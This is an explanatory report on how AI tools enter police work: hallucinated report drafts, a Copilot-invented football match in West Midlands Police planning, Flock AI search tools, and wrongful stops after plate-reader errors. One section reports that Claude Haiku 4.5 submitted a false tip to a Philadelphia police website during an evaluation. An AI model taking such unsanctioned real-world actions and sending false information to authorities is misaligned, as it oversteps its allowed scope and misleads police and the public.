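In December 2025, an AI program wrote a police report in Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) explains that the body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department was testing two AI programs, Draft One and Code Four, and Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* attributes the report to Draft One. In the AI Incident Database's slightly different account, an officer blames a Harry Potter film for a draft that mentioned a frog and a magic book that grants wishes. There may have been two such drafts, or one story may have changed in the retelling.

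Nobody would charge a suspect based on that report. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a Heber City sergeant said the department learned from the episode how important it is to correct drafts. But officers could spot the mistake only because the film was a fairy tale. If a crime drama had been on instead, a line about a gun or a threat could have entered the report and seemed plausible.

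Noise can also cause errors in the transcript itself. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that Draft One worked poorly on patrols of the downtown bar district. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, warns that speech-recognition software sometimes makes things up, so the language model may add its own errors to a transcript that is already wrong.

Wrong names and license plates are harder to notice. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested Form One for seven months, and Forbes obtained their emails through a public records request. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* reports that officers complained the tool got names and plates wrong even when someone had clearly stated them in the footage. One officer said a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. In 2024, the city's police chief had called Draft One "incredibly popular" with his officers.

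An officer can't spot a wrong name or a wrong digit in a license plate just by reading the draft, since "Daniel Harris" is as believable as "Daniel Harrison". The officer has to remember the correct version or look it up. The wrong plates in Lafayette show that fabricated or misread identifiers are a practical problem in report drafting, although the emails don't establish how often they occurred or whether any reached a final report.

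Prosecutors in King County, in the Seattle area, told police agencies not to use AI to draft reports, according to Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). Their memo described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. In the memo, as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*, the prosecutors acknowledge that officers must vouch for the text under penalty of perjury, but predict that some errors are so small that they "will be missed in review".

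Fradella and White, citing an October 2026 report by Australia's ABC News, describe a serious error in an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The draft said someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life, but she had said on the body-camera recording that there were "no threats or anything like that". The cause is unknown, though the model may have reversed her statement because "threats" and "firearm" appear together in many police reports.

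Nothing in the false sentence would have alerted a reader. An officer who had dealt with several similar calls that week might easily have accepted it, and it could have affected a decision about bail or a protective order. The officer who caught it was testing the software and had gone back to the recording. More Australian police may soon receive such drafts. Sainsbury (2026) reports in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail* that police there have already spent $400 million on Axon's Tasers, cameras and cloud storage, and that AI for writing reports is next.

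### A narrative from one sentence and several images

The closest documented case to a VLM description in an official record involves ChatGPT, a general chatbot not designed for police work. In November 2025, US District Judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on the use of force during the immigration crackdown in the Chicago area. A footnote describes body-camera video in which an immigration agent gives ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, then asks it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report. According to Fortune (2025), Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermines the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

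The agent gave the model far less information than Draft One receives. A transcript records what people said and in what order. A few still images can show a crowd, a street and perhaps a canister on the ground, but they can't establish whether the agent gave a warning or how long he waited before using force, facts that often decide whether force was justified. A full narrative has to cover those facts, so the model would have had to take them from the agent's one sentence or invent them.

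It is still uncertain how many of the false statements came from ChatGPT, and Ellis's wording, "may explain", is suitably cautious. FOX 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* quotes her finding about an agent who claimed to have waited "a considerable amount of time" but rolled tear gas toward protesters without giving them a chance to comply. The agent had an obvious motive to write that himself. ABC7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force* reports that video contradicted the official account in nearly all the examples in the opinion, which suggests a problem much wider than one agent's use of a chatbot.

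The uncertainty is itself a problem for a court. A lawyer can ask an agent why he wrote a false sentence, but if a model expanded one sentence and some images into several paragraphs, the agent may not know which details came from him. In this case, the court learned that the agent had used ChatGPT only because a body camera recorded him doing it.

### What the trials measured

Adams and colleagues ran the first experimental test of Draft One, but they measured how long reports took rather than how accurate they were, so the test does not show whether officers correct such errors. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester to use the software and 43 to write reports as usual. The officers submitted 755 reports during the trial, and the department's records system logged when an officer opened and submitted each one.

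In the main analysis, which the researchers had specified in advance, reports took 29.7 minutes less with Draft One, with a standard error of 39.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

−29.7 ± 1.96 × 39.6

which runs from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The difference isn't statistically significant, but an interval this wide doesn't show that the tool had no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, assuming that report times had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. In the trial's main model, the variation between reports was 519 minutes, probably because some reports stayed open for days.

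Their other analyses are more useful. When they removed the longest 5% of reports, Draft One added 2.9 minutes, with an interval from 4 minutes saved to 10 lost. On a logarithmic scale, which compares times by percentage and reduces the influence of very long reports, it saved about 2%, with an interval from 20% saved to 20% lost. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect. A small saving is possible, but the trial is hard to reconcile with the 82% in Axon's marketing, at least for the report as a whole. Officers also have to enter data on every person and item of property, which Draft One doesn't do for them.

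The 82% figure came from a testimonial by the Fort Collins police. Adams told Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that he had suspected it was "flimsy" because it relied on officers' own estimates. When his team later surveyed the Manchester officers who had used Draft One, about half said it had saved them time. Adams calls this belief false. Some of them may have been right, since an average near zero can include gains for some officers and losses for others. Still, the survey is a good reason not to evaluate these tools by asking users whether they like them.

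A later experiment, which the ACLU describes, is more relevant to errors. Researchers including Adams recruited 92 police supervisors who ranked sergeant or above and averaged 22 years' experience approving reports. The supervisors evaluated 80 reports from the trial without knowing that officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. When asked to guess which ones, they did no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by an estimated amount equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but their ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read.

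The supervisors doubted the accuracy of the AI-assisted reports more than that of the others, but approved both at the same rate. If that also happens in practice, a supervisor's approval adds little protection. The officers had presumably edited the AI-assisted reports before submitting them, so their own review had not removed the difference in perceived accuracy.

The result has two weaknesses. The ratings show how accurate the reports seemed, which is different from a count of false statements, and a smooth invention could earn a high rating. The statistical evidence is also modest. The p-value for accuracy was 0.038, and the supervisors rated five qualities. If AI made no difference to any of them and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

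1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Ratings from the same people aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to want a second study.

The Carnegie Mellon exercise, in which experienced officers missed many planted mistakes, tests review more directly. It used prewritten reports, so it may differ from ordinary police work, where officers remember the incident but may read the draft at the end of a long shift. A better test would compare signed reports with the recordings and count the false statements in reports written with and without AI. Neither of the Manchester studies did this. Axon's Draft One makes such a test harder for outsiders because it does not keep the first draft, which would show what officers corrected.

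### Why officers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including their own observations. It can lead an officer to accept a false statement in the draft, such as the threat in the Australian test, or to overlook an important omission, such as a suspect's gesture that the microphone could not record. Omissions are easy to miss because a polished paragraph looks complete.

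Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, warns in the RTI International discussion that officers watch a new tool carefully at first and then become complacent. If he is right, short trials will overstate how well officers review drafts after a year of daily use. A more accurate tool could make this worse, because an officer who has read 50 clean drafts in a row may start to skim.

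Adams and Quinn both argue that writing a report helps an officer remember the incident more than reviewing someone else's text does. An officer who has forgotten part of an incident has less to check the draft against. Quinn's worst case is an officer who tells a court that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it. The memory argument is plausible, and Quinn cites early research on people who write with AI, but the Manchester trial didn't test what officers remembered.

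Even an attentive officer may lack the time to check a draft properly. An officer can catch an absurd error like the frog just by reading the draft, and can correct a name from good notes, but may have to replay part of the recording to confirm that a woman reported no threats. Checking every important sentence this way takes up time that departments hope to save. Anchorage's deputy police chief said that reviewing drafts reduced the time saved by generating them. A British study of a different tool, which the ACLU also cites, found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

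The two main promises of these products therefore conflict, because thorough checking uses up some or all of the time saved. A department that reports large time savings should ask how much of that time comes from officers checking less.

### Safeguards in the software

Axon has added several features to keep officers involved, including gaps they must fill, deliberate errors for them to find, and a minimum share of the text they must write, according to Adams and colleagues. The department can adjust that minimum. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative, according to Fradella and White.

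The placeholders are sensible because they show the officer where information is missing. But EFF says officers can quickly delete them, and deleting one is easier than finding the missing information. A rule about how much the officer writes has a similar weakness because it measures effort, not accuracy. An officer could add a long, irrelevant paragraph and leave a false name in the next sentence.

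Planting deliberate errors in a draft gives better evidence that the officer has read it. An officer who deletes an absurd planted sentence was probably reading, but might still have missed the false threat in the Australian draft, which looked entirely normal. To test for that, the software would have to plant believable mistakes that can be detected only by checking the recording, such as a changed digit in a license plate number. Few departments would want to risk one ending up in a sworn report.

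A department could still plant errors to learn how often its officers miss a given type of mistake. It could do this safely on old cases, as the Australian police did. If officers missed, for example, 30 of 100 changed license plate numbers, the department would have a reason to require a check of every plate against the recording.

Most departments would struggle to run such tests or to judge the settings a vendor recommends. The Federation of American Scientists points out that about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and therefore very few technical staff.

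Some departments have instead limited the kinds of cases in which officers may use the tools. In 2024, police in Oklahoma City used Draft One only for minor incidents that did not lead to an arrest, while Lafayette allowed it for any kind of case. The Oklahoma City rule reduces the harm an error can do, though it doesn't make the drafts more accurate. A minor report can still become important later, when the same people are involved in something more serious.

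The officer's signature is the last safeguard. EFF notes that Utah requires officers to certify that they checked an AI-assisted report for accuracy. A signature makes it clear who is responsible and may encourage some officers to take more care. But an officer who has missed an error signs in good faith, so the signature doesn't help the next reader tell whether the report is accurate.

### The case for the tools

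Many officers want these tools, and departments continue to adopt them. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use them. The COPS Office reports that many agencies using such software call it a "game changer" that saves hours of writing. Adams has warned against giving too much weight to his trial, which he told KQED concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The trial also took place in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so a newer version of Draft One could save time even though the one in Manchester did not.

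AI drafts can also be more complete than an officer's own account. In 2024, one user told the Associated Press that a draft had included a detail he had missed. A transcript preserves exact words that an officer may forget within an hour, and contradictions between two witnesses may be easier to see when both statements are in writing. Some products ask officers whether they have interviewed witnesses or looked for security cameras. Adams thinks these prompts could be useful because busy officers often leave out basic details such as a witness's phone number, but he knows of no study that has tested them.

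If the officer didn't remember the detail he had missed, he couldn't confirm it from memory, and a false detail would have looked the same to him. A draft is most useful when it supplies details the officer doesn't remember, but that is also when it most needs to be checked against the recording.

Axon ran its own blind study of report quality, in which 24 reviewers with backgrounds in law enforcement, criminal law and inclusion each evaluated ten narratives. Two people reviewed each narrative, so there must have been about 120. According to Adams and colleagues, Axon found that the Draft One narratives had better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon had an interest in the result, and terminology matters much less than accuracy in a police report. Still, the study's design was reasonable, and its finding of similar completeness is compatible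 with the later study by Adams and others, which found no reliable difference in overall quality.

AI drafts are also best compared with the reports officers write themselves, which have flaws of their own. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, officers were copying and pasting stock phrases long before Draft One, and many reports sound alike as a result. Officers also misremember, and some lie. The agents in Ellis's case gave false accounts that their own camera footage contradicted. A draft based strictly on an accurate transcript might have made some of those falsehoods harder to write, because an officer has to see an inconvenient sentence in a draft before deleting it.

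AI may reduce some errors while adding others. It is probably better than a tired officer at recording what people said, but it is worse at recording what the officer saw. It can also add a false detail that nobody at the scene believed or had any reason to invent. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a routine theft report and an account of a violent arrest.

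Adams suggests a different process, in which the officer first makes an outline, handwritten notes or a spoken summary, the AI turns this into readable prose, and the officer then goes through every sentence. He expects this to preserve more of the thinking that goes into writing a report. It also gives the officer an independent record for checking the draft. If the notes say "K?R 4??1, rest unreadable" and the draft says "KMR 4271", the officer can see that three characters were not in the notes.

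## How AI output enters police intelligence

Much of the information that guides police work never reaches a judge. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management*, part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, defines intelligence as collected information that staff have developed for action. It helps commanders decide whom to watch, where to send officers and which car to stop. The people named in an intelligence file seldom know that it exists, so they rarely get to challenge it as a defence lawyer can challenge evidence in court.

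Intelligence also moves from file to file. An analyst copies a sentence from an email into a plan, a commander repeats it at a meeting, and someone who was there puts it in a letter. Any doubts in the original can get left out. An analyst can link the owner of KMR 4271 to the robbery based on the officer's signed report, and a second analyst can rely on the first one's summary, without either of them opening the frame.

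### Grading an AI statement

British police grade intelligence with the 3x5x2 system, which has three grades for the source, five for how the source knows the information, and two codes for sharing it. Under the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, a source can be a machine, such as a CCTV camera. A source is graded reliable only if it is competent and its past information has proved accurate, untested if it lacks that record, and not reliable if staff have grounds to doubt it, including doubts about technical equipment.

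Under these rules, a VLM that nobody has checked on similar footage can be graded "untested" at best. Known failures on blurred plates would justify grading it "not reliable" for that task. Either way, staff should try to corroborate a plate reading before acting on it.

The guidance has no separate grade for AI output, so the examples in this table are one way to apply the five information grades.

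| Grade | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The source knows it first-hand | An officer reads K?R 4??1 from the frame |
| B | The source knows it indirectly, and separate grade A intelligence supports it | A VLM outputs KMR 4271, and a witness who saw the car independently remembers the same plate |
| C | Someone else told the source | An officer passes on a plate that a colleague mentioned |
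| D | Staff have no means of assessing it | A chatbot makes a claim without linking to a source |
| E | Staff suspect that it is false | A chatbot describes a football match that is missing from the fixture list |

The grade depends heavily on what the officer enters as the source. An officer who lists the shop's camera as the source could grade KMR 4271 as reliable, first-hand information. That grade may be right for the camera, but the camera didn't record the M, the 2 or the 7.

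Another rule makes the mistake harder to notice. The text of an intelligence report must not indicate whether its source is human or technical. This protects informants and covert equipment, but it also keeps readers from learning that a plate came from a VLM. The intelligence unit keeps the original, so someone with access can trace the plate later, but most readers have only the grades to tell them that the plate may be unreliable.

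The College of Policing's *Intelligence report*, an earlier version of the guidance, has two rules that suit chatbots better. Staff must file a separate report for new intelligence they find through internet research, and must record which databases they searched. Filing a separate report for a chatbot's answer would at least require someone to grade the answer.

The closest American rules apply to federal intelligence agencies, and local police don't have to follow them. Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. For the blurred plate, an analyst would have to write that the frame shows K?R 4??1, that a VLM suggested the other characters and that 2,600 plates fit. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words such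 as "likely" (55% to 80%), so an analyst couldn't justify using that word with an uncalibrated confidence score.

Directive 206 requires citations in finished analytic products so that readers can see what a statement is based on. A citation to a chatbot's answer would show where a claim came from, which the text of a British report may not do. An analyst would still need to open the page the chatbot relied on to check whether the claim is true.

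### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police were planning for a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. The city's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on safety at sports grounds, had to consider whether away fans could attend.

The force's chief constable at the time, Guildford (2026), later described in a letter to MPs how a false claim entered the planning. On 5 September, an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to research when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. The silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan, received the result by email and noted it in the plan. On 17 September, the intelligence manager repeated it at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets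 the strategy. The claim then appeared in the written report that the advisory group received on 24 October.

According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, Guildford told MPs that an officer had searched football intelligence systems for earlier matches, found nothing and then "basically Googled". A European match in London would normally leave some trace in those systems, so the empty result was a warning that Copilot's answer might be wrong. The force could have checked a fixture list in minutes.

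Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the Home Secretary. His preliminary letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), listed eight inaccuracies in the October report. One was the invented match, and the others concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax.

The report said, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had gone into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 officers had been deployed. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors the figure was 1,200, while the force's records of their briefing listed about 2,000. The commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli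 national team match in Paris.

Some of the Amsterdam errors also came from AI. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, cites confidential evidence that several key claims originated in a Copilot query. AI-generated information was already in a letter that the gold commander sent to the advisory group on 10 October. The committee doesn't say which claims came from Copilot, so the software's errors are hard to separate from the officers' exaggerations. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", which suggests that error was human.

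### How much the AI error mattered

The order of events doesn't suggest that Copilot's invented match caused the ban. The advisory group decided against away fans on 16 October, after two oral briefings that Cooke found largely accurate. Eight days later, when it met to reassess the risk, it received the written report that included the West Ham match.

The invented match could still have influenced the police recommendation, because commanders had known about it since September. Cooke writes that the inaccuracies in the force's written communications would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended a ban. But the Amsterdam claims probably mattered more, so the lesser-known Copilot errors may have done more harm than the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee describes the force's view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point", and the invented match offered little information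 about how fans behave.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation and how strongly it argued for a ban. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) gives the inspectorate's definition of this bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes. The bias can make an AI error more dangerous, because officers who already expect trouble have little reason to check a claim that fits their expectations. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played any part in the recommendation.

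He also found that some of the material in the October report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate all of the material. The College of Policing's *Evaluation* requires staff to establish where information came from and whether it is accurate, whichever part of the force holds it. Sending everything through specialists would not have been enough here unless someone also looked for a record of the match, since the person who used Copilot was an intelligence manager.

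Poor records made the errors harder to investigate. Nobody recorded the force's video meeting with Dutch commanders on 1 October. The officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email, so Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

### Denial, admission and investigation

Guildford twice gave MPs the wrong explanation for the invented match. On 1 December 2025, he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. According to the Home Affairs Committee, people within the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by then, but nobody had told him. Guildford says he found out on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence in a letter three days later.

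The committee concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him specifically about AI in December, so he had five weeks to find out. The Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him, and he retired.

An assistant chief constable told an ethics panel on 17 September that the force had a policy on access to Copilot and its permitted uses, and was still working out what training it needed, according to minutes found by the JC, a Jewish newspaper. On the same day, the intelligence manager briefed the gold group on the invented match. The committee saw evidence suggesting that this use of Copilot was unauthorised. The policy didn't prevent the error, and the claim went from file to file without a label identifying its source to the chief constable.

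In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure that the October report received enough scrutiny. The IOPC is also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

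West Midlands Police turned Copilot off, but other forces responded less strongly. Harris (2026), in *Police still using AI tool despite inaccurate evidence*, found at least 21 forces in England still using it in February 2026. Only eight of the UK forces that answered questions about their AI policy said staff could not use it in investigations. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported a separate IOPC investigation into a senior Derbyshire officer's alleged use of Copilot in criminal cases.

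Microsoft told Harris that its workplace version of Copilot cites its sources so that users can check them, and that it differs from the free consumer chat service, which some police admitted using. It isn't clear which version produced the West Ham match. Banning one product also has limited effect because, as a lawyer quoted by Jacques points out, AI-written answers now appear in ordinary search engines and browser plug-ins. An officer who has "basically Googled" something may be reading AI output without choosing to. Requiring staff to open and record the original page would cover both deliberate and unintended use of AI.

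### A false tip to Philadelphia police

AI output can also enter police files without an officer asking for it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which discloses the wider problem of its models taking unintended actions on real websites.

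The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times. About two months passed before anyone detected and reported the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The spam label kept this tip from doing much harm, but it doesn't show that police can recognise tips written by AI. A tip with a believable name and street might have reached a detective. Under the British system, police would normally treat an anonymous tip as untested and grade its information D, which is suitably cautious whether a person or a model wrote it. They could become less cautious if the same model sent several similar tips, since these might look like accounts from several witnesses.

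### Searching for suspects in plain language

Police also use AI tools such as Flock's FreeForm to search camera networks for people they can't yet name. WIRED reconstructed part of Flock's interface from code that the company sends to officers' browsers, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. The reporters found an AI "watch list", which monitors video from part of a city until someone appears who fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs".

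The software displays a warning that AI can make mistakes, but officers have no reliable way to judge how often it does. They can rate the results for relevance and accuracy, and the system uses the ratings to refine the results. This could help if officers rate carefully, but an officer who approves every man resembling a suspect may get more results showing men who resemble the suspect.

Flock logs all queries and blocks some search terms, including ones related to race. But 404 Media reports that searches have sometimes mentioned a target's race or signs of political affiliation, so either the blocks have not always worked or they were added after those searches. A log can show what an officer searched for, but not whether the footage shows the right person.

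WIRED also reconstructed OS Investigate, a tool that Flock is still testing. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the tool can combine vehicle sightings with case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 are for finding patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. One is for finding vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another is for finding people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and asking for a detailed "workup" on three of them.

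Patterns like these fit many innocent people. Suppose that 400 of a city's 40,000 cars visit three or more shops in three days, and that four of those 400 belong to shoplifters. Even if a search for this pattern finds all four, 99% of the cars it returns belong to people who aren't shoplifters. The tool can then add names, relatives and addresses to the plates, which makes the results look more like a list of suspects without adding evidence of a crime.

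The wording of a prompt can make this worse. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, warned that officers can "lead the AI", and contrasted "Do you see any criminal patterns" with "Find me criminal patterns". Unlike the question, which a model can answer with a no, the instruction implies that there is something to find. The request for three workups has a similar effect, because it calls for three people whether or not any of them deserves attention.

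The exposed code contained prompts and search forms, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. WIRED therefore could not establish whether the model is instructed to abstain when the evidence is weak, or how often its answers are wrong. Flock did not dispute WIRED's description of the features. It said OS Investigate is in development with a small group of police partners and may change before a wider release.

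### When one error looks like two sources

Circular reporting happens when one piece of information reaches an analyst by several routes and appears to come from independent sources. Suppose the VLM's description of the getaway car, including the plate "KMR 4271", goes into a video log. An officer then reads the plate aloud near a body camera, and Draft One puts it in a police report. The analyst finds the same plate in two files with different authors and dates, but both entries came from a single VLM answer.

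A simple calculation shows why this matters:

odds after two reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

L₁ is how many times more likely the first report is if the claim is true than if it is false. L₂ is the same ratio for the second report, given that the first exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain car was at the robbery, or odds of 1 to 9. A report with a ratio of 8 raises the chance to 47%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 88%.

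But if the second report is a copy, it would repeat the plate whether or not the plate was right, so L₂ is 1 and the chance stays at 47%. With three fabricated characters in the plate, even the first report may be much weaker evidence than this example assumes.

An answer from a different model may not be independent either, if both models were trained on similar material. Even a real sighting can mislead. If a plate reader photographs KMR 4271 the next morning, the photo confirms that a car with this plate exists, but not that the car was at the robbery.

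The British guidance anticipates this problem by requiring that the supporting information for grade B be independent and not come from the same original source. But an analyst who sees only sanitised reports may be unable to check this, because the text of those reports must not reveal the kind of source. A shared reference number for the original recording or AI answer would let the analyst recognise when reports repeat the same information, without revealing anything sensitive about the source.

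By late October 2025, one Copilot search had put the West Ham match into an email, a tactical plan, a briefing and a report. The published findings don't show that anyone mistook these copies for separate confirmations. An officer told Cooke that the force had based its main media messages on the October report, which spread some of its errors beyond police files. If a news site repeats such a claim, another force's chatbot may later find the article and cite it as a source.

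## Mistaken stops and arrests after plate and face matches

An error in an intelligence file does the most harm when police act on it. No documented arrest has yet resulted from a plate number that a VLM invented, so the best evidence of what happens when officers trust a machine identification comes from older technologies. Police have used plate readers since at least the late 1990s, according to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. Face recognition software, which compares a face in an image with a database of photographs and returns similar faces, has contributed to known wrongful arrests since 2019.

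Mistaken stops and arrests have different causes. Sometimes the software misreads a plate, or reads it correctly but police records are out of date. Sometimes officers draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate photograph. A check that catches one kind of mistake can miss the others.

### Misread plates

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2 and flagged his vehicle as stolen. An officer stopped him at gunpoint and ordered him to lie down. When Upchurch walked away, the officer released a police dog, which bit him.

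The stolen vehicle was a tan Chevrolet Malibu and Upchurch was driving a red Dodge pickup, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*. His lawsuit alleges that the officer read the pickup's real plate number to a dispatcher before the dog attack but continued because Upchurch's behaviour seemed suspicious. (The two plate numbers printed in the article differ in three places, so at least one of them is probably a typing error.)

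Police charged Upchurch with resisting arrest and obstruction, but the charges were dismissed four months later. The local television station WTOL reports that an internal investigation cleared the officer over the dog but reprimanded him for not comparing the plate with the alert. Upchurch lost his job as a forklift driver because of his injuries, and then lost his home, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law filed in a lawsuit over plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia. He later settled with the city whose police had arrested him.

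A one-character mismatch also led to the armed stop of a family in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026. Their plate was APX 55X, and the stolen one was APX 55Y. Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* reports that officers had handcuffed both parents before a dispatcher radioed that nobody had reported the family's plate stolen. The couple's six-week-old baby was in the car. If the dispatcher had checked the plate before the stop, officers would have had no reason to draw their guns.

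A 2009 San Francisco case more closely resembles the robbery example with the blurred plate. A camera on a police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. It was dark, and the photograph was too blurry for the officer to check the reading. The plate itself was legible, but nobody compared it with the alert until about 20 minutes after officers had surrounded Green at gunpoint.

Some near matches are deliberate. A Flock representative quoted by Schneier explained that police want an alert even when only some of the characters match, because they sometimes have only a partial plate. The company trains officers to compare the full plate themselves. Alerting on partial matches is a sensible way to search for a plate such as K?R 4??1, but it makes the system's accuracy depend on the officer who checks the alert.

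### Correct readings and outdated records

Officers who compare the plate with the alert won't catch an error in the hot list itself. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the city's police cameras made about 210.6 million plate readings. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the software had read the plate correctly but then found that the vehicle wasn't stolen. Another 337 alerts led them to stolen vehicles.

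Some commentators add these figures and report that 161 of 498 alerts, or 32%, were false. The inspector general didn't calculate that share, and it is only a rough guide. The review also counts 68 alerts that led to arrests. If none of those alerts are among the 337 recoveries, the false share falls to 28%.

The data are also limited to alerts from cameras inside police cars, and the software records "no action taken" whenever an officer doesn't enter a result. Most of the alerts fall into that category, which could include unreported misreads. The review therefore gives no misread rate.

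404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* attributes the false stolen-car alerts to plate readers in its headline, though its text explains that the records were outdated or inaccurate. It also treats all 161 alerts as stops, but the inspector general counted alerts that officers looked into, and some of those cars may have been parked.

A more accurate camera would have produced the same 161 alerts. The police department blamed other agencies or owners for being slow to clear plates from hot lists. An expiry date would remove some old entries automatically. Manual entries by the Los Angeles police expire after three days, while those by the county sheriff's department stay until someone deletes them.

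Outdated hot list entries have led to stops elsewhere too. In Jackson Township, Ohio, police detained Michael Smith because his plate was on a hot list in connection with a missing child. Cleveland police had already found the child in a hospital but hadn't removed the plate from the list. In California, sheriff's deputies held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint over a rental car that had been stolen and recovered earlier that year. An officer can catch such errors only by asking the agency that entered the plate whether it is still looking for the car.

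### An accurate photograph of the wrong car

On 26 November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a man who had pointed a gun at someone during an attempted carjacking. They tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo near the scene, but it fled before anyone could read its plate. The Times of San Diego reports that 23 seconds after the attempted stop, a Flock camera five miles away photographed another red Alfa Romeo. Hugo Parra was a passenger in it. For both sightings to be of the same car, it would have needed an average speed of

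5 miles ÷ 23 seconds ≈ 780 miles per hour

A detective wrote that he "recognized" the car from its red paint and tinted windows. Officers arrested Parra and two friends at a cigar lounge. Parra wore a white hooded sweatshirt, but the victim had described a gray one. When police brought the victim to see the men, he identified Parra by his jacket, beard and skin color. Officers found no weapon in the car.

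Parra spent nearly a month in jail, although 10News' *Two men sue the city of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* dates his release to mid-December. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

The timestamp proves that his friend's car was not the one that fled. It doesn't by itself prove where Parra was during the carjacking, about ten minutes earlier, but police had found him only because they mistook his friend's car for the fleeing car. According to the lawsuit, a Flock search for the friend's plate would have shown that the car came straight from an apartment complex. Officers used the camera network only to find a suspect, though it also held evidence that could have cleared Parra.

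In Colorado, an officer accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package because Flock cameras had photographed her truck in the area. He refused to watch her dashboard video. In Detroit, police handcuffed Isoke Robinson and took her Dodge Charger for three weeks after a plate reader photographed it two miles from a shooting. Her Charger had fog lights, unlike the one at the shooting.

### How many cases there are

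The Institute for Justice's July 2026 count includes 27 cases, about a third of them caused by machine errors. It covers only fixed cameras, so Green's case isn't in it. In nearly two thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake.

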